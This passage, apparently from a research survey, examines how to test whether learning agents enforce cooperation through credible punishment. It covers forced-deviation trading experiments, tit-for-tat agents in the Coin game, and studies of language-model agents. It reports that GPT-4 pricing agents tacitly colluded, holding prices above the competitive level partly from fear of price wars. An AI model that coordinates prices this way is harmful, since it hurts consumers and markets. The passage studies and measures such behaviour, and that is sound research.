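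Comparing the punisher's response with its alternatives is more revealing. Selling faster left its average cost about the same as if it had ignored the deviation. Koulouris and Campajola sampled thousands of similar selling plans and found that the punisher could have earned more while hurting the deviator less. They take its choice of a less profitable response as a sign that it learned to punish.

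The result suggests that the punishment is not credible, because a milder response earned more over the whole remaining game. The punisher is therefore not playing a best response off path, and the pair is not in exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. It might still be in Nash equilibrium, or in approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium if the extra profit is small enough.

The deadline gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Both agents must sell whatever they have left in the last period, and reasoning backwards from there shows that few punishments are credible, as in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. If the closed-loop equilibrium is the only equilibrium from every position, agents that do better than it cannot be playing a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

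Trades close to the tested deviation became more common until about episode 18,000 of 40,000 and then rarer, which Koulouris and Campajola interpret as deterrence developing. A simpler explanation is the training schedule, which steadily reduced the agents' random experimentation until episode 30,000. That would have made any trade away from their usual one rarer, whether or not other agents punished it.

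Koulouris and Campajola report that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) combined forced deviations with best-response experiments in simulated electricity markets, and found temporary punitive bidding followed by recovery in some configurations.

### Reciprocity in a grid world

In the pricing and trading games, a deviation is a single number. In games where agents move around a map, cooperating and defecting are patterns of behaviour, so the tester first has to decide what counts as a deviation. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) handled this by training the cooperating and defecting patterns separately.

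One test used the Coin game, in which two players collect coins on a five-by-five board. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Agents trained on their own points learned to take every coin, while those trained on the sum of both players' points learned to take only their own colour.

Lerer and Peysakhovich then built an agent, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, that switches between the two patterns. It estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperative play. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough for the partner to lose about four times that amount, then cooperates again. The table gives the row player's average points over games of 1,000 rounds.

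| | Against always cooperative | Against always selfish | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 69 | −56 | 66 |
| Always selfish | 108 | 2 | 33 |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A quick test of reciprocity is to play an agent against one cooperative and one selfish partner and compare the partners' scores. Against the tit-for-tat agent, the cooperative partner scored 66 and the selfish one 33, so a partner did better by cooperating. Against the agent that always cooperates, the cooperative partner scored 69 and the selfish one 108. An agent can look reciprocal because it treats the two partners differently, but if the selfish one still scores higher, the agent's punishment is too weak.

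The test covers only two of the partner's possible policies, so it doesn't show how the agent would fare against a partner that cheats a little at a time and stays just below the threshold. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that a higher threshold leaves the agent more open to this. In the table, the best reply to the tit-for-tat agent is to always cooperate, which earns 66, while playing tit-for-tat earns 63. Two tit-for-tat agents are therefore close to an equilibrium among these three policies, but not exactly in one.

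They also ran what amounts to an exploiter test, fixing one player's policy and training a new selfish agent against it, 20 times for each kind of opponent. The new agents learned to exploit the player that always cooperates, but they learned to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent. Their failure to exploit tit-for-tat is more convincing because the same learner could find an exploit when there was an easy one. But the learner saw only the board, not how close the tit-for-tat agent was to its threshold or whether a punishment was under way. An exploiter with that information might do better.

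### Language models

A language-model agent reads a description of the game and its history, then writes its next move. Its policy consists of the model, the instructions and any notes it carries from round to round, so a test result for one set of instructions may not hold for another. The model usually doesn't change during play, so that part of the policy is already frozen, although a longer history can lead to different behaviour.

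Forced deviations are unusually easy to test with language-model agents. The tester copies the history up to some round, changes the rival's last price in one copy, and asks the model for its next move in both. Repeating each request many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers. If the agent keeps notes, the tester should let it rewrite them after the change, because old notes that describe a cooperative rival could keep the agent from punishing a deviation it would otherwise punish.

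In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices against each other. Prices settled above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected how far above. Fish et al. also examined off-path behaviour and concluded that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

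That conclusion concerns the reasons for the agents' choices. An agent might write in its plan that a price cut would start a price war, whether or not its rival would retaliate. If the rival would do nothing, the case would resemble a self-confirming equilibrium. Telling the two cases apart requires observing how the rival responds to an actual price cut, and measuring how much the agent is giving up requires finding its best response.

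Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) come closer to a forced-deviation test in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, where models played short repeated games against each other and against scripted partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting after a partner had defected just once, even when the partner cooperated from then on. This is how grim trigger behaves, and it would make an early defection unprofitable. But the games had a fixed number of rounds, so full cooperation would not be an equilibrium even against a partner that punishes this harshly.

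OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the two sets of results may not hold for later models. Repeating the tests on a newer model would be cheap, as would a simple search for profitable deviations. Testing ten scripted deviations, such as permanent undercutting by various amounts, over 50 periods with 20 repetitions each would take 10,000 requests to the model. If the tester then measured the best deviation again in new games, its gain would give a lower bound on the best-response gain.
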